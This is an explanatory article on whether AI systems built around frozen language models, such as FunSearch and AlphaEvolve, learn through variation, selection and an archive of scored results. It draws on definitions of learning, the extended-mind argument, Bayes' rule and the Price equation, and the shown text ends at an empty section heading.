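# Whether AI systems with frozen weights learn through variation, selection and a record of results

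## Frozen models and the search loops built around them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training, and its context, which is the text supplied for that one call. Developers usually fix the weights after training and then offer the model to users. A model with fixed weights is called a frozen model. Since about 2023, several research groups have put frozen models inside programs that use the model to generate many candidate solutions to a problem, score each one automatically, keep a record of the good ones and copy some of them into the context for the next attempt. Such generate-and-select systems resemble evolution by natural selection, and they have produced new results in mathematics and faster code for Google's computers. Researchers disagree about whether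 these systems also learn, because the model itself doesn't change during a run.

### Weights, training and context

During training, a network makes predictions, and an algorithm measures the error in each one and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After enough of these steps, the network can write grammatical English, recall facts and produce working code. Developers often then train it further, for instance by fine-tuning on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Each change to the weights, at either stage, is called a weight update.

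The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle, in which a company collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version, evaluates it and releases it. An advantage of this cycle is that a government institute can test for dangerous capabilities in the same fixed model that users later receive. It also means that the released model gains nothing from its conversations with those users.

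A frozen model can still behave differently from one call to the next. It is a fixed function from a context to a probability distribution over outputs, and the software around it draws an output at random from that distribution. A different context gives a different distribution, so a model given a half-working program will tend to write different code from the same model given only the problem statement. The model retains nothing from the context after the call, so a later call can use that text only if an outside program has stored it and supplies it again. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, because nothing passes from the context into the weights.

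### Why many hold that a frozen model cannot learn

"Continual learning" means acquiring new knowledge and skills on an ongoing basis, which a frozen model has stopped doing. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the subject, notes a growing sense that this is one of the areas where the gap between humans and AI is largest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave an example in a 2025 essay on AI timelines for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and co-write essays. These are short, text-only tasks that should suit the models, but he rated the results five out of ten. It bothered him more that the results did not improve. His human editors notice small things, think about what the audience responds to and get better over the months, but with a model he can only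 keep rewriting the instructions.

Patel compares this to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt. At the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel argues that nobody will learn the instrument from the notes, however good they become. He grants that models do learn within a session. After he rewrites a bad paragraph himself, their suggestions for the next one improve, but that understanding is lost when the session ends. He also doubts that written summaries can preserve it, at least outside software engineering. Even there, he has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar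 job as easily as a person. In December 2025, again on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment under the first essay that people on the job mostly notice what went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning could do something similar. Current systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree. He is defending further training, so his objection does little to weaken Patel's point about the frozen model.

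Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) make a more technical version of this complaint about search loops in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. They say that these systems store past attempts and use them to build better prompts, which can help the model improve earlier solutions, but that "the LLM itself cannot improve". They compare the model to a student who keeps guessing at a hard assignment without internalising the ideas behind it. In their notation, the model draws each output from a distribution that depends on its weights θ, the problem description d, an earlier solution s and some notes c on past attempts. During the search, s and c change and can get better, but d and θ stay fixed. Their remedy is to update θ during the search by training the model on its own attempts at the one problem.

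Patel thinks that text passed from one session to the next is a poor way to carry experience, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues accept that it improves the solutions and deny only that it improves the model.

The reply is that both complaints describe the model, but experience accumulates in the whole system, which includes an archive of past candidates and their scores. If that record changes what the system does next and makes it do better, the system has learned, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

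### FunSearch

The best-known early system of this kind is FunSearch, which a Google DeepMind team (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, published in *Nature*. FunSearch pairs a "pre-trained (frozen)" model with an evaluator, a program that scores each candidate. The team credits 2022 work by Lehman and colleagues with first coupling a language model to a scoring program in this way. The user writes the evaluator and a skeleton program, and the search rewrites only the function in the skeleton that makes the important decisions. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of that function in ascending order of score, followed by the empty heading of a third version for the model to complete. The team used an off-the-shelf coding model without training it on their problems, drew on the order of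 a million samples from it, and found larger solutions to a combinatorics problem than mathematicians had known. They described the model's role modestly, as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

### One round of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is the successor to FunSearch, also from Google DeepMind. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) extended the method from single functions of ten or twenty lines to whole files with hundreds of lines, in any programming language. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of model samples, while FunSearch had used millions. Google has since sold the system as a cloud service, which became generally available in July 2026.

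Before a run starts, a person supplies a complete first program, marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and writes the evaluator. The first program can be very crude, such as a set of one-line functions that return constants, but the evaluator can't be crude because everything later depends on its scores. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer is entirely responsible for the evaluator. The system then repeats a short cycle, which Novikov and colleagues give in six lines of pseudocode and illustrate with a program that trains an image classifier.

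1. The system samples a parent program from the archive, together with a few other programs to serve as inspiration. In the illustration the parent classifies 86.2% of the test images correctly and the other program 79.6%.

2. A component called the prompt sampler assembles the context for the model. It contains general instructions, the earlier program with its scores, the parent with its scores, and rules for the format of the answer. Users can add equations or research papers, and the sampler can vary the wording of the instructions at random so that the prompts differ more from one another.

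3. The model, here in the role of proposer, generates an edit. The sample output opens with a diagnosis (the network has only three processing blocks, so more capacity and some regularisation should help) and then gives two replacements, one that raises the number of blocks to six and one that swaps the training algorithm for a close relative. Each replacement pairs the exact old text with the new text, which lets an ordinary program apply it mechanically to produce the child program.

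4. The evaluator runs the child and returns one or more numbers. Some evaluations take seconds, but Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours on a single candidate. To save effort the evaluator can start with easy tests and drop candidates that fail them. It can also call a language model to grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity.

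5. The system stores the child in the archive along with its scores and outputs, and the child can now become a parent itself.

Many such rounds run at once, without waiting for one another. The original version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a run of the commercial version generates 100 programs by default and at most 100,000, and the evaluator can attach short written diagnoses to a score to inform later edits.

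The image classifier in the example is itself a neural network, and running the child program in step 4 can involve training it from scratch. This training changes the classifier's weights but not those of Gemini, which wrote the edit.

This differs from plain repetition because the last step stores solutions that the first step can reuse. If the system never added anything to the archive, each round would start from the user's original program. The run would then amount to independent sampling, or best-of-N, which draws N candidates without reference to one another and keeps the best. Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat best-of-N as the simplest search method and the reuse of stored solutions as the step beyond it. Reuse lets a new attempt begin where an old one stopped, so the system can build a long chain of edits that no single call would produce. Measuring how much this adds in practice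 requires ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what that part contributes.

### Islands and the grid

Both systems are designed to keep a variety of candidates. If the highest-scoring program were always chosen as the parent, the archive would soon fill with its close relatives, and the search would get stuck if small edits to that program led nowhere.

FunSearch divides its programs into islands, subpopulations that evolve separately. Every island starts with a copy of the user's program. For each prompt, the system picks an island at random, takes both example programs from it, and adds the offspring to the same island. Every four hours, it wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare this to running several small experiments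 side by side, abandoning those that have stalled and giving the promising ones more time.

Within an island, FunSearch groups together programs that have identical scores on every test input. It first picks a group, then picks a program from that group, favouring shorter ones. The probability of picking a group with overall score s is proportional to exp(s/T), where a higher "temperature" T weakens the preference for high scores. If two groups score 10 and 12, FunSearch picks the better one about seven times as often as the other when T is 1, but only about 1.6 times as often when T is 4. T falls steadily as programs accumulate on the island and returns to its starting value at fixed intervals, so FunSearch alternates between sampling widely and concentrating on the highest-scoring groups.

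The grid comes from MAP-Elites, an older evolutionary algorithm that sorts candidates into cells by some property other than their score and keeps the best candidate in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as examples. A long and complicated program with a mediocre score can therefore survive if no other program of similar length and complexity scores higher. OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, combines the two devices and gives every island its own grid. The blog post *AlphaEvolve's Architecture* (2026) explains that prompts then typically include high scorers alongside programs chosen for variety.

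Novikov and colleagues describe their archive only as "inspired by" a combination of MAP-Elites and islands, so FunSearch's published rules are the better guide to the details. They also report that scoring programs on several metrics often improves the result even when the user cares about just one. This may be because programs that excel in different ways have different structures, and a prompt containing several of them leads to more varied ideas. Google Cloud calls AlphaEvolve "fundamentally" a "monotonic hill-climbing algorithm". That description fits the best score on record, which cannot fall as long as the archive keeps its best program, but a given round may well start from a weaker one.

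### What varies and what is selected

AlphaEvolve's developers themselves compare it with evolution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports on its use in mathematics, calls the cycle "a loop that mimics natural selection", in which the model introduces the variation and the evaluator serves as the fitness function. The population consists of programs, which get scores, leave descendants and die out. The model plays the role of mutation. It is a far better-informed source of changes than random copying errors, but the loop does not select among versions of it. This is explicit in the cloud service, where Google Cloud stores the choice of model with each run, and a later change of the default model does not affect existing runs. A customer who combines two models also sets the share of calls that each one receives.

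The rule that picks the parents is equally fixed. The University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents, a set of lecture notes, writes AlphaEvolve's variation step as Generate(Sample(P)), where P is the population. Sample is an algorithm that engineers wrote beforehand, and Generate is a single call to the model, which cannot test its edit or try again within that call. AVO, an Nvidia system from March 2026, replaces both steps with an agent, a program in which the model can look through earlier solutions, read documentation and run the evaluator several times before it commits to a candidate. The model then helps choose what to build on, but the search still keeps or discards pieces of code.

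These systems usually evolve code. In AlphaEvolve, the code may be the solution itself, a function that constructs the solution, or an algorithm that searches for it within a fixed computing budget. AlphaEvolve can also evolve its own prompts. The model suggests instructions, and a separate database handles them in the same way as the programs. EvoSkill, another system in the Virginia notes, selects among written skills, which are folders of instructions and helper scripts that a coding agent consults. It keeps a new skill only if the skill raises performance on held-out tasks. Other researchers apply selection to the agent's own code, which controls when to call the model and what to put in its context.

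In Patel's saxophone lesson, students receive only notes about a performance, because nobody can hand over the performance itself, whereas AlphaEvolve gives the next call the whole previous program to edit. Patel partly allows for this difference when he exempts software engineering, as a "very text-based" field, from his doubts about summaries. The exemption extends as far as the problems whose solutions someone can write as code and score automatically, and Novikov and colleagues place tasks that need manual experiments outside that range.

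*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), the product announcement for the commercial version, says that AlphaEvolve's feedback loop "allows the system to learn and improve over time". It gives no argument for the word "learn", but it applies the word to the system rather than the model, and the design supports at least that choice, because whatever a run has gained is stored in the archive. If an engineer deleted the archive halfway through a run, the same model would have to start again from the user's first program, whereas a different model given the archive could continue from the best program so far.

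## What counts as learning, and which part of the system would be doing it

Whether a generate-and-select system learns depends partly on what "learning" means. The most widely quoted definition comes from *Machine Learning*, a 1997 textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. As reproduced in KDnuggets' *A Concise Explanation of Learning Algorithms with the Mitchell Paradigm* (2018), it says that a program learns from some experience E if its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P, "improves with experience E". The definition doesn't mention weights, and neither does Mitchell's restatement of it in a 2006 paper, which refers to a "system" and requires that it "reliably improves", according to the Chinese study notes *The Discipline of Machine Learning 笔记* (2016).

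Herbert Simon, who worked in AI, economics and psychology, defined learning in 1983 as adaptive changes that let a system do better the next time it meets the same task, or other "tasks drawn from the same population". This definition appears in the lecture notes *Intro to Machine Learning*. *Continuous learning requires durability, not weight updates* bases its argument on another of Simon's definitions, which requires a "more or less permanent" change in the system's capacity to adapt to its environment.

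A frozen model on its own doesn't learn by either standard, because a given prompt produces the same distribution of outputs no matter how many calls came before it.

The answer can be different for the whole loop, which meets Mitchell's definition if its proposals get better as the archive grows. The experience E is the record of scored candidates, the task T is the user's problem, and the performance measure P is based on the evaluator's scores. The archive also persists after each call to the model, so its growth is a lasting change of the sort Simon required. *Learning In Autonomous Robots* contrasts Simon's view that learning depends on an internal change with a later one from the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who measured learning by a change in outward behaviour. A search loop can change in both ways, but the archive lies outside the model, so its growth is an internal change only if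 "internal" means internal to the loop.

It is harder to say whether the improvement Dwarkesh Patel saw within a single session counts as learning. *Continuous learning requires durability, not weight updates* excludes this kind of gain because it disappears with the context. The cognitive scientist Jim Davies would probably include it. In *What is Learning?* (2017), he counts even the Venus flytrap as a learner, because its trap closes only when a second touch follows the first within 20 seconds, which requires a brief memory of the first touch. The dispute mostly doesn't affect search loops, because their archives are stored on disk.

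### How proposals can change while the weights stay fixed

A formula makes the division of labour clearer. Let H_t be the archive at round t, d the description of the task, and θ the model's weights. The selection rule picks an earlier candidate s from the archive with probability reuse(s | H_t). The model then turns s into a new candidate x with probability π_θ(x | d, s). Adding up over every s that the rule might have picked gives the probability that the system proposes x in that round:

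p_t(x) = Σ_s reuse(s | H_t) π_θ(x | d, s)

Real prompts usually contain several earlier programs and their scores, in which case s stands for the whole selection.

Only the archive carries the subscript t, so any change in p_t must come from the archive. Suppose the archive contains just program A, and the model turns A into some excellent program x once in a hundred attempts, so the system's chance of proposing x is 0.01. A lucky edit then adds program B, which the model turns into x once in ten attempts, and the selection rule starts to pick B four times out of five. The chance rises to 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.082, about eight times higher. The model is no better at editing A or B than before, but it is now usually given B. Some theorists describe selection as a kind of Bayesian updating because it shifts probability towards whatever has scored well.

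In independent sampling, p_t is the same in every round, but the best score on record still tends to rise with the number of draws, just as the tallest of a hundred strangers is usually taller than the tallest of ten. It is therefore safer to let P in Mitchell's definition measure the quality of the next proposal, which stays flat however long the run lasts. If P measured the best score on record, independent sampling could count as learning.

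Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe deployed AI systems in similar terms. They write a system's behaviour as a composite policy π = (π_θ, π_S), where π_θ is the language model and π_S is everything else that persists between tasks, such as tools, code and memories. An update rule F takes both parts, together with the observations collected so far, and produces the next version of each:

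(π_θ,t+1, π_S,t+1) ← F(π_θ,t, π_S,t, Obs_1:t)

The archive of a search loop belongs in π_S. AlphaEvolve's version of F adds programs to the archive and leaves the model, π_θ, unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes π_θ. Lin and colleagues define improvement across tasks through either kind of change as a form of continual learning, so their notation can't be used to decide whether "learning" is the right word. It does show that π_S and π_θ together can improve without any change to the model.

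### The parallel with gradient descent

One reason to deny that a loop learns is that engineers have fixed the model and the selection rule in advance, so that only stored data change. But the same is true of ordinary training. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeats one rule:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t)

Here L measures the network's error, ∇L shows how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Training changes the weights, which are a large file of numbers, but this rule stays the same throughout, as does the program that combines the weights with an input to produce an output. Lin and colleagues criticize gradient updates for this. They group them with simple memory systems that append text and retrieve it later, because in their view both follow a fixed procedure that cannot reason about what went wrong.

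A neural network doesn't adjust its own weights. A separate program, the optimiser, calculates the changes and writes them in. The weights are still part of the network, whereas the archive is separate from the model, but some standard learning algorithms have no weights to adjust. In the k-nearest-neighbours method, training consists of storing labelled examples, and the program classifies a new case by looking up the stored examples most similar to it.

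Even so, a weight update can change the network's response to any input, including new ones, while a stored program affects only the calls whose prompts contain it or something derived from it. Gradient descent also uses each batch of data to compute which direction to change every weight, whereas an evaluator may return a single number for a whole program. These differences could make an archive a much weaker way of learning, but they don't support the argument from fixed rules, which would also count against gradient descent.

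### A 20-bit example

A small search problem shows how much an archive can add. The target is a hidden string of 20 zeros and ones, and the evaluator counts how many bits of a candidate match it. The proposer simply flips one random bit of the string it receives. The archive holds the best string so far, and a new string replaces it only if it scores higher.

Suppose the first string has 10 wrong bits. A random flip hits a wrong bit half the time, so the first improvement takes 2 evaluations on average. With 9 wrong bits left, the next takes 20/9, and so on until the last wrong bit, which takes 20. The average total is

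20/10 + 20/9 + 20/8 + … + 20/1 ≈ 58.6

or about 59 evaluations. An independent guess is right with probability 1 in 2^20, so independent guessing needs 1,048,576 evaluations on average. The best of 59 such guesses would typically have about 15 correct bits.

The proposer has no information about the target and never changes. At the start of the search, p_t gives the target a probability of zero, because one flip can't correct ten wrong bits. When only one wrong bit remains, the probability is 1/20. The search would be faster if the context also listed the positions already tested, because a proposer that could read the list would test each position once and finish within 20 evaluations.

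The search depends heavily on the evaluator giving credit for partly correct strings. If the evaluator reported only whether the whole string was right, its results would not show whether a flip had helped or hurt. An archive of failed guesses could still prevent repeats, but that would only halve the average number of guesses needed with independent guessing, to about 524,000.

If the target is then replaced with a new random string, the archive's perfect answer to the old problem matches the new target in about half its positions, as any random string would. The search therefore needs about 58 evaluations on average, the same as from a random start. (The figure is slightly below 59 because the number of wrong bits now varies around 10.) If the new target differed from the old one in only three positions, the average would fall to about 37. So this loop acquires an answer that is useful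 again only for problems with similar answers, and it acquires nothing about how to search.

A language model generates far better candidates than random bit flips do, and an archive of programs can contain ideas that suit many problems. Both make carry-over more likely than in this example, but they don't guarantee it.

### Would a filing cabinet count?

A definition of learning that includes a search loop may be too broad. A filing cabinet becomes more useful each time somebody files a document in it, but few people would say it learns. In *Machine Learning*, her lecture notes on Mitchell's textbook, Riddle accepts that his definition covers a database that its users update.

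Davies lists four marks of learning and treats an event as a better example the more of them it has. The marks are that the change happens to an information-processing system, is meant to improve future action, responds to the system's own experience, and is made by the system itself. A memory-foam mattress changes shape for a purpose when someone lies on it, but in normal use the shape does not represent anything. Sharpening a knife improves it without giving it any information.

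The filing cabinet stores information but has little else on the list, since it detects nothing and a clerk does all the filing. AlphaEvolve fits the list much better, because its own software records each result and responds to the scores in order to find better programs. Davies considers the evolution of species a poor example of learning, partly because it has no purpose, but he makes an exception for evolution that a programmer has designed. AlphaEvolve could still be learning even though a person writes its evaluator, just as a student can learn from homework that a teacher has marked. The user supplies a way of marking the programs but doesn't supply the answers.

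By the same criteria, some weight updates seem doubtful as examples of learning. Davies considers brain surgery and *Matrix*-style downloads of skills bad examples because someone else makes the change. A model is in a similar position when a company collects feedback and fine-tunes the next version. The natural way to still count this as learning is to include the training process in the system that learns. A defender of search loops can likewise include the archive and the selection rule.

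The objection has some force once a loop has solved its problem. If a user poses the 20-bit problem again with the same target, the system can read the answer from the archive, as a clerk would from a filing cabinet. Stored material is stronger evidence of learning when it helps the system produce something that isn't already stored. Every improvement during the search meets this standard, because the system produces a new child from a parent in the archive.

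A record without selection is closer to plain storage. Lin and colleagues built a system called A-Evolve, in which one model solves tasks while another studies the failures and writes tools and notes for the first. Normally, the system keeps a change only if it passes tests. When they removed this check, the store filled with defective tools and patches that worked only for particular cases, and performance fell further than when they removed any other component. The model still did better with this unfiltered store than with no store at all.

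### Otto's notebook

Another objection is that the archive, though useful, is only a tool. A carpenter doesn't become more skilled by buying a better saw, and a model with a fuller archive may likewise be the same model with better equipment.

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) use a thought experiment to examine where a thinker ends and its tools begin. Two people, Inga and Otto, are going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere and uses to write down new information. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks. They then add Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but walks to 51st Street because he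 once wrote down that address by mistake.

Two copies of a frozen model with different archives resemble Otto and his twin, who differ only in what is written in their notebooks. Clark and Chalmers point out that behaviour "may change completely" when the internal structure stays the same but the external records differ. They also argue that removing the external part lowers competence just as removing part of the brain would, and that this gives it a claim to be part of the cognitive process.

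"The Extended Mind" lists four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, accepts that information automatically, and consciously endorsed it in the past. The paper treats the last feature as debatable. An archive has the first two to a high degree, because the software consults it in every round. Endorsement is harder to find, since the evaluator approved the stored program and the prompt presents it to the model as something to improve. Otto also opens his notebook himself, whereas in AlphaEvolve a separate program decides what the model will see.

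The argument has never won general agreement. *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010) collects papers from the debate, including Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa's reply, "Defending the Bounds of Cognition". A common criticism is that regular contact with a thinker doesn't make an object part of the thinking. Critics have also objected that marks on paper get their meaning from the people who read them, and that Otto remains in control. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain more contentious than the claim that outside devices can take part in a person's cognitive processing.

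The system can be the learner even if the archive isn't part of the model's mind, so these criticisms matter less here. Davies gives the example of a theatre company that gets better at marketing its shows with the help of its sales records, which aren't part of any employee's mind. He acknowledges that the idea of such distributed cognitive systems is controversial, but thinks that people who accept it would probably agree that such systems can learn. In a search loop, the model is like an employee who does most of the inventive work while the organisation keeps the records.

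The tool objection is stronger when it concerns the product a company sells. Clark and Chalmers discuss the view that real cognition is whatever a person can take into any environment, and reply that what counts is reliable access. A frozen model is extremely portable, since the same weights can serve thousands of customers at once, but one customer's archive doesn't help the others unless somebody shares it. So the claim that frozen AI can't learn is correct if it refers to the model all those customers use, and fails only if it extends to each customer's loop.

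### Four tests

The word "learning" can refer to several achievements, and a system can manage some without the others. The four tests used here to tell them apart are retention, benefit, carry-over and compounding. These tests combine parts of the definitions above and are not an established standard. Some researchers, such as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, define learning more strictly.

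Retention means that past results persist and alter later proposals. It comes from Simon's requirement of a lasting change. In the formula, H_t must persist from one round to the next and p_t must depend on it, so a log file that no later call reads would not count. An experimenter could test for this dependence by swapping in a different archive and seeing whether the proposals change.

Benefit means that the stored results improve later proposals, as Mitchell's definition requires. The right comparison is with the same model given the same number of evaluations but no archive, because the best score also rises with repeated independent sampling. When Lin and colleagues tried an older prompt-search method, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, completed 30% of the 50 test tasks with the revised prompt and 32% without it, a difference of one task. The method had retained a result from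 its training tasks but gained nothing measurable from it, so retention alone is not enough to show learning.

Carry-over means that experience helps on new tasks. Simon's phrase "tasks drawn from the same population" suggests this, as does Mitchell's reference to a class of tasks, although a single repeated task satisfies both definitions. The 20-bit loop easily passes the tests of retention and benefit but shows no carry-over to an unrelated target. A-Evolve did better on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model must complete everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. It built up its store on 50 training tasks, and Lin and colleagues then measured performance on 50 different ones. Haiku's success rate doubled from 32% to 64%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 86% to 90%, a gain of only two tasks.

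This is evidence that a written store can help with problems it was not written for. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tools and notes that Haiku used, so some of Haiku's gain may have come from a stronger model's help. Lin and colleagues also found that Haiku did better with stores written by larger models. The training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, so the result shows carry-over to similar problems but not how far it extends.

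Compounding means that the system gets better at improving. Neither Mitchell nor Simon requires this, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't obviously do it, since its update rule stays the same. It is a separate test because a system that passed it could improve faster and faster, rather than steadily. Lin and colleagues report that A-Evolve kept improving as they increased the number of update steps from 1 to 12, but an unchanging method could produce that result. Compounding would require earlier results to make later improvements easier or larger than they would otherwise have been.

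In the 20-bit search, successive improvements take more evaluations, from 2 for the first to 20 for the last. Suppose every target in a long series reads the same forwards and backwards. A system that detected this could start each search from a symmetrical string and flip matching bits in pairs. It would then have 10 pairs to get right, about 5 of them wrong at the start, and would need about 23 evaluations instead of 59. The simple loop can't discover this pattern however many targets it solves, because its archive stores only strings and nothing in the loop can change how it flips bits.

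## How far natural selection is a learning algorithm

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every genuine gain in knowledge, whether a species' adaptation to its surroundings or a scientist's new idea, depends on a process he named "blind variation and selective retention". The process needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a means of preserving and reproducing the selected ones. "Blind" means that a variation is no more likely to arise because it would work, though variations needn't all be equally likely.

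Campbell accepted that people seldom solve problems by guessing blindly. He argued that sight, memory and reasoning are shortcuts that earlier variation and selection produced, and that they still involve a kind of trial and error that takes less effort, as when somebody tries a move in their head before making it.

Biologists usually give some version of three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others because of how they differ (differential reproduction). None of these conditions requires genes or even life, and the programs in AlphaEvolve's archive meet all three. The programs differ, a child copies most of its parent's text, and better-scoring programs tend to become parents more often. Picking the best of N independently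 sampled candidates involves selection but not evolution, because no candidate descends from another and so there is no heredity.

A process that meets these conditions will evolve, but it won't necessarily learn. One argument that it does learn starts from the arithmetic of selection.

### The match with Bayes' rule

Suppose that a population of 100 individuals contains three variants in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that their fitnesses, the average numbers of offspring they leave, are 1, 2 and 4. The 50 individuals of the first variant leave 50 offspring, the 30 of the second leave 60, and the 20 of the third leave 80. If offspring are exact copies of their parents and replace them, the next generation has 190 members in the proportions 50/190, 60/190 and 80/190, or about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. In general,

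new frequency = old frequency × fitness / mean fitness

where the mean fitness here is 1.9.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has the same form:

new probability = old probability × likelihood / average likelihood

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Suppose a mechanic gives three possible faults in a car probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A warning light comes on in 10% of cars with the first fault, 20% with the second and 40% with the third. If the light is on, the average likelihood is 0.19 and the revised probabilities are again 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. The likelihoods are a tenth of the fitnesses, but the results are the same because they depend only on the ratios.

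Darwin's cousin Francis Galton built a physical model of this calculation for a lecture in 1877. *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, by John O. Campbell (2016; not the psychologist Campbell), describes it. Beads in a top compartment represented the parents' traits. They fell into a second compartment, where a partition shaped like the fitness curve diverted some out of sight, and the survivors dropped into a third. Statisticians have since rediscovered the device and use it to teach Bayes' theorem.

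If the fitnesses stay the same, the third variant makes up 65% of the population after a second generation and over 99.8% after ten. But if a fourth variant with a fitness of 10 is possible and nobody in the population has it, its new frequency is 0 × 10 / 1.9 = 0, and it stays at zero in every later generation. Similarly, no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior probability is zero. Selection only changes the proportions of variants that already exist, so anything new has to come from variation. In a search loop, the selection rule can make the system return to a good program more often, but only the proposer can write a better one.

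Theorists disagree about how much the match with Bayes' rule explains. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, wrote that the Bayesian analogy, as it then stood, provided "little more than a match of labels". One can call the initial population the prior, the relative fitnesses the new information and the next generation the posterior, but he thought this renaming taught biologists nothing important about selection. He left open whether the analogy could be developed further, but preferred to describe selection as the accumulation of information about the environment.

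Campbell replies that the frequency equation is "clearly an instance of Bayes' theorem" and that anything that performs Bayesian updates is by definition doing Bayesian inference. He thinks most people resist this because they assume only minds can infer. He also expects a practical benefit, because biologists could borrow results from statistics, machine learning and control theory.

Natural selection and Bayesian updating follow the same formula, but this is weaker evidence that selection learns than it seems. If two generations contain the same variants, dividing each variant's new frequency by its old one gives numbers that can serve as likelihoods. Any change in the proportions therefore counts as a Bayesian update, even one caused by luck. Selection gathers evidence only if success depends on some lasting feature of the environment. In a search loop, the evaluator normally provides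 this feature by applying the same test in every round. If it gave out scores at random, the frequencies would still follow the formula, but the archive would contain no useful information about the problem.

### The Price equation

The frequency formula assumes perfect copying. In 1970 George Price published a more general equation that also allows offspring to differ from their parents. It describes the change in the average value of some trait z:

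change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here w is relative fitness (fitness divided by the population's mean), and Δz is the average z of a variant's offspring minus the variant's own z. Cov is covariance, which is positive when individuals with a high z tend to leave more offspring, and E is an average over the population. The first term is the change due to selection. The second is the change due to imperfect transmission, weighted by how many offspring each variant leaves.

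If the three variants are programs with scores of 1, 2 and 4, and each program's fitness equals its score, the mean score before selection is 1.9. With perfect copying, the new mean is 0.26 × 1 + 0.32 × 2 + 0.42 × 4 = 2.58, so the selection term is 0.68. Frank shows that when the trait is fitness itself, this term equals the variance in fitness divided by the mean, here 1.29 / 1.9. If every program had the same score, the variance would be zero and selection would not change the mean score.

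Now suppose that each child is an edited version of its parent, and that good programs are easier to break. Edits lower the score by 0.2 on average for the first two programs and by 1.0 for the best one. The transmission term is then −0.54, and the mean rises by only 0.14. If a better-informed proposer produced children that scored 0.1 higher than their parents on average, whichever parent it edited, the transmission term would be +0.1 and the mean would rise by 0.78. The equation therefore separates the effect of the selection rule from the effect of the model's edits, provided that someone records the scores of parents and children. However, it describes only average scores, and the user of a search loop mostly cares about the best program. A proposer that usually lowers scores can still be useful if one edit in a hundred is excellent, because the next round of selection can build on that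 edit.

In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) argues that the equation covers learning algorithms as well as natural selection. He rewrites it as

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

where θ is a list of traits or parameters. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric M rescales the resulting step, the bias b collects changes that don't come from selection, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, M describes how much the traits vary and how they vary together, while f comes from comparing the fitness of individuals with different traits. If the population shrinks towards a single point, those comparisons turn into the gradient that gradient descent uses, and M can be a plain step size. Newton's method, a classic way of finding the maximum of a function, has a different M that allows for the curvature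 of the function. Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, adds momentum from earlier steps, which Frank places in b. He also includes Bayesian updating, with likelihood in the role of relative fitness.

Gradient descent can calculate a slope from one set of weights, whereas selection has to estimate it from differences between individuals. Selection therefore cannot move a population in a direction in which it doesn't vary. If every program in an archive uses the same algorithm, selection cannot favour a different one, however good it would be. This is another reason to use devices such as islands, which help to maintain variation.

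However, the equation has much the same weakness as the match with Bayes' rule when used as proof that selection is learning. Frank states that his law is "not an empirical hypothesis" and that its starting point is just a notation for dividing change into parts. The Price equation holds for a population that is getting worse, and it would hold for the average weight of the pebbles on a beach. Because it fits every possible change, it can't distinguish learning from other kinds of change. Distinguishing them requires a definition of learning that some processes don't meet.

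### What selection can and cannot find

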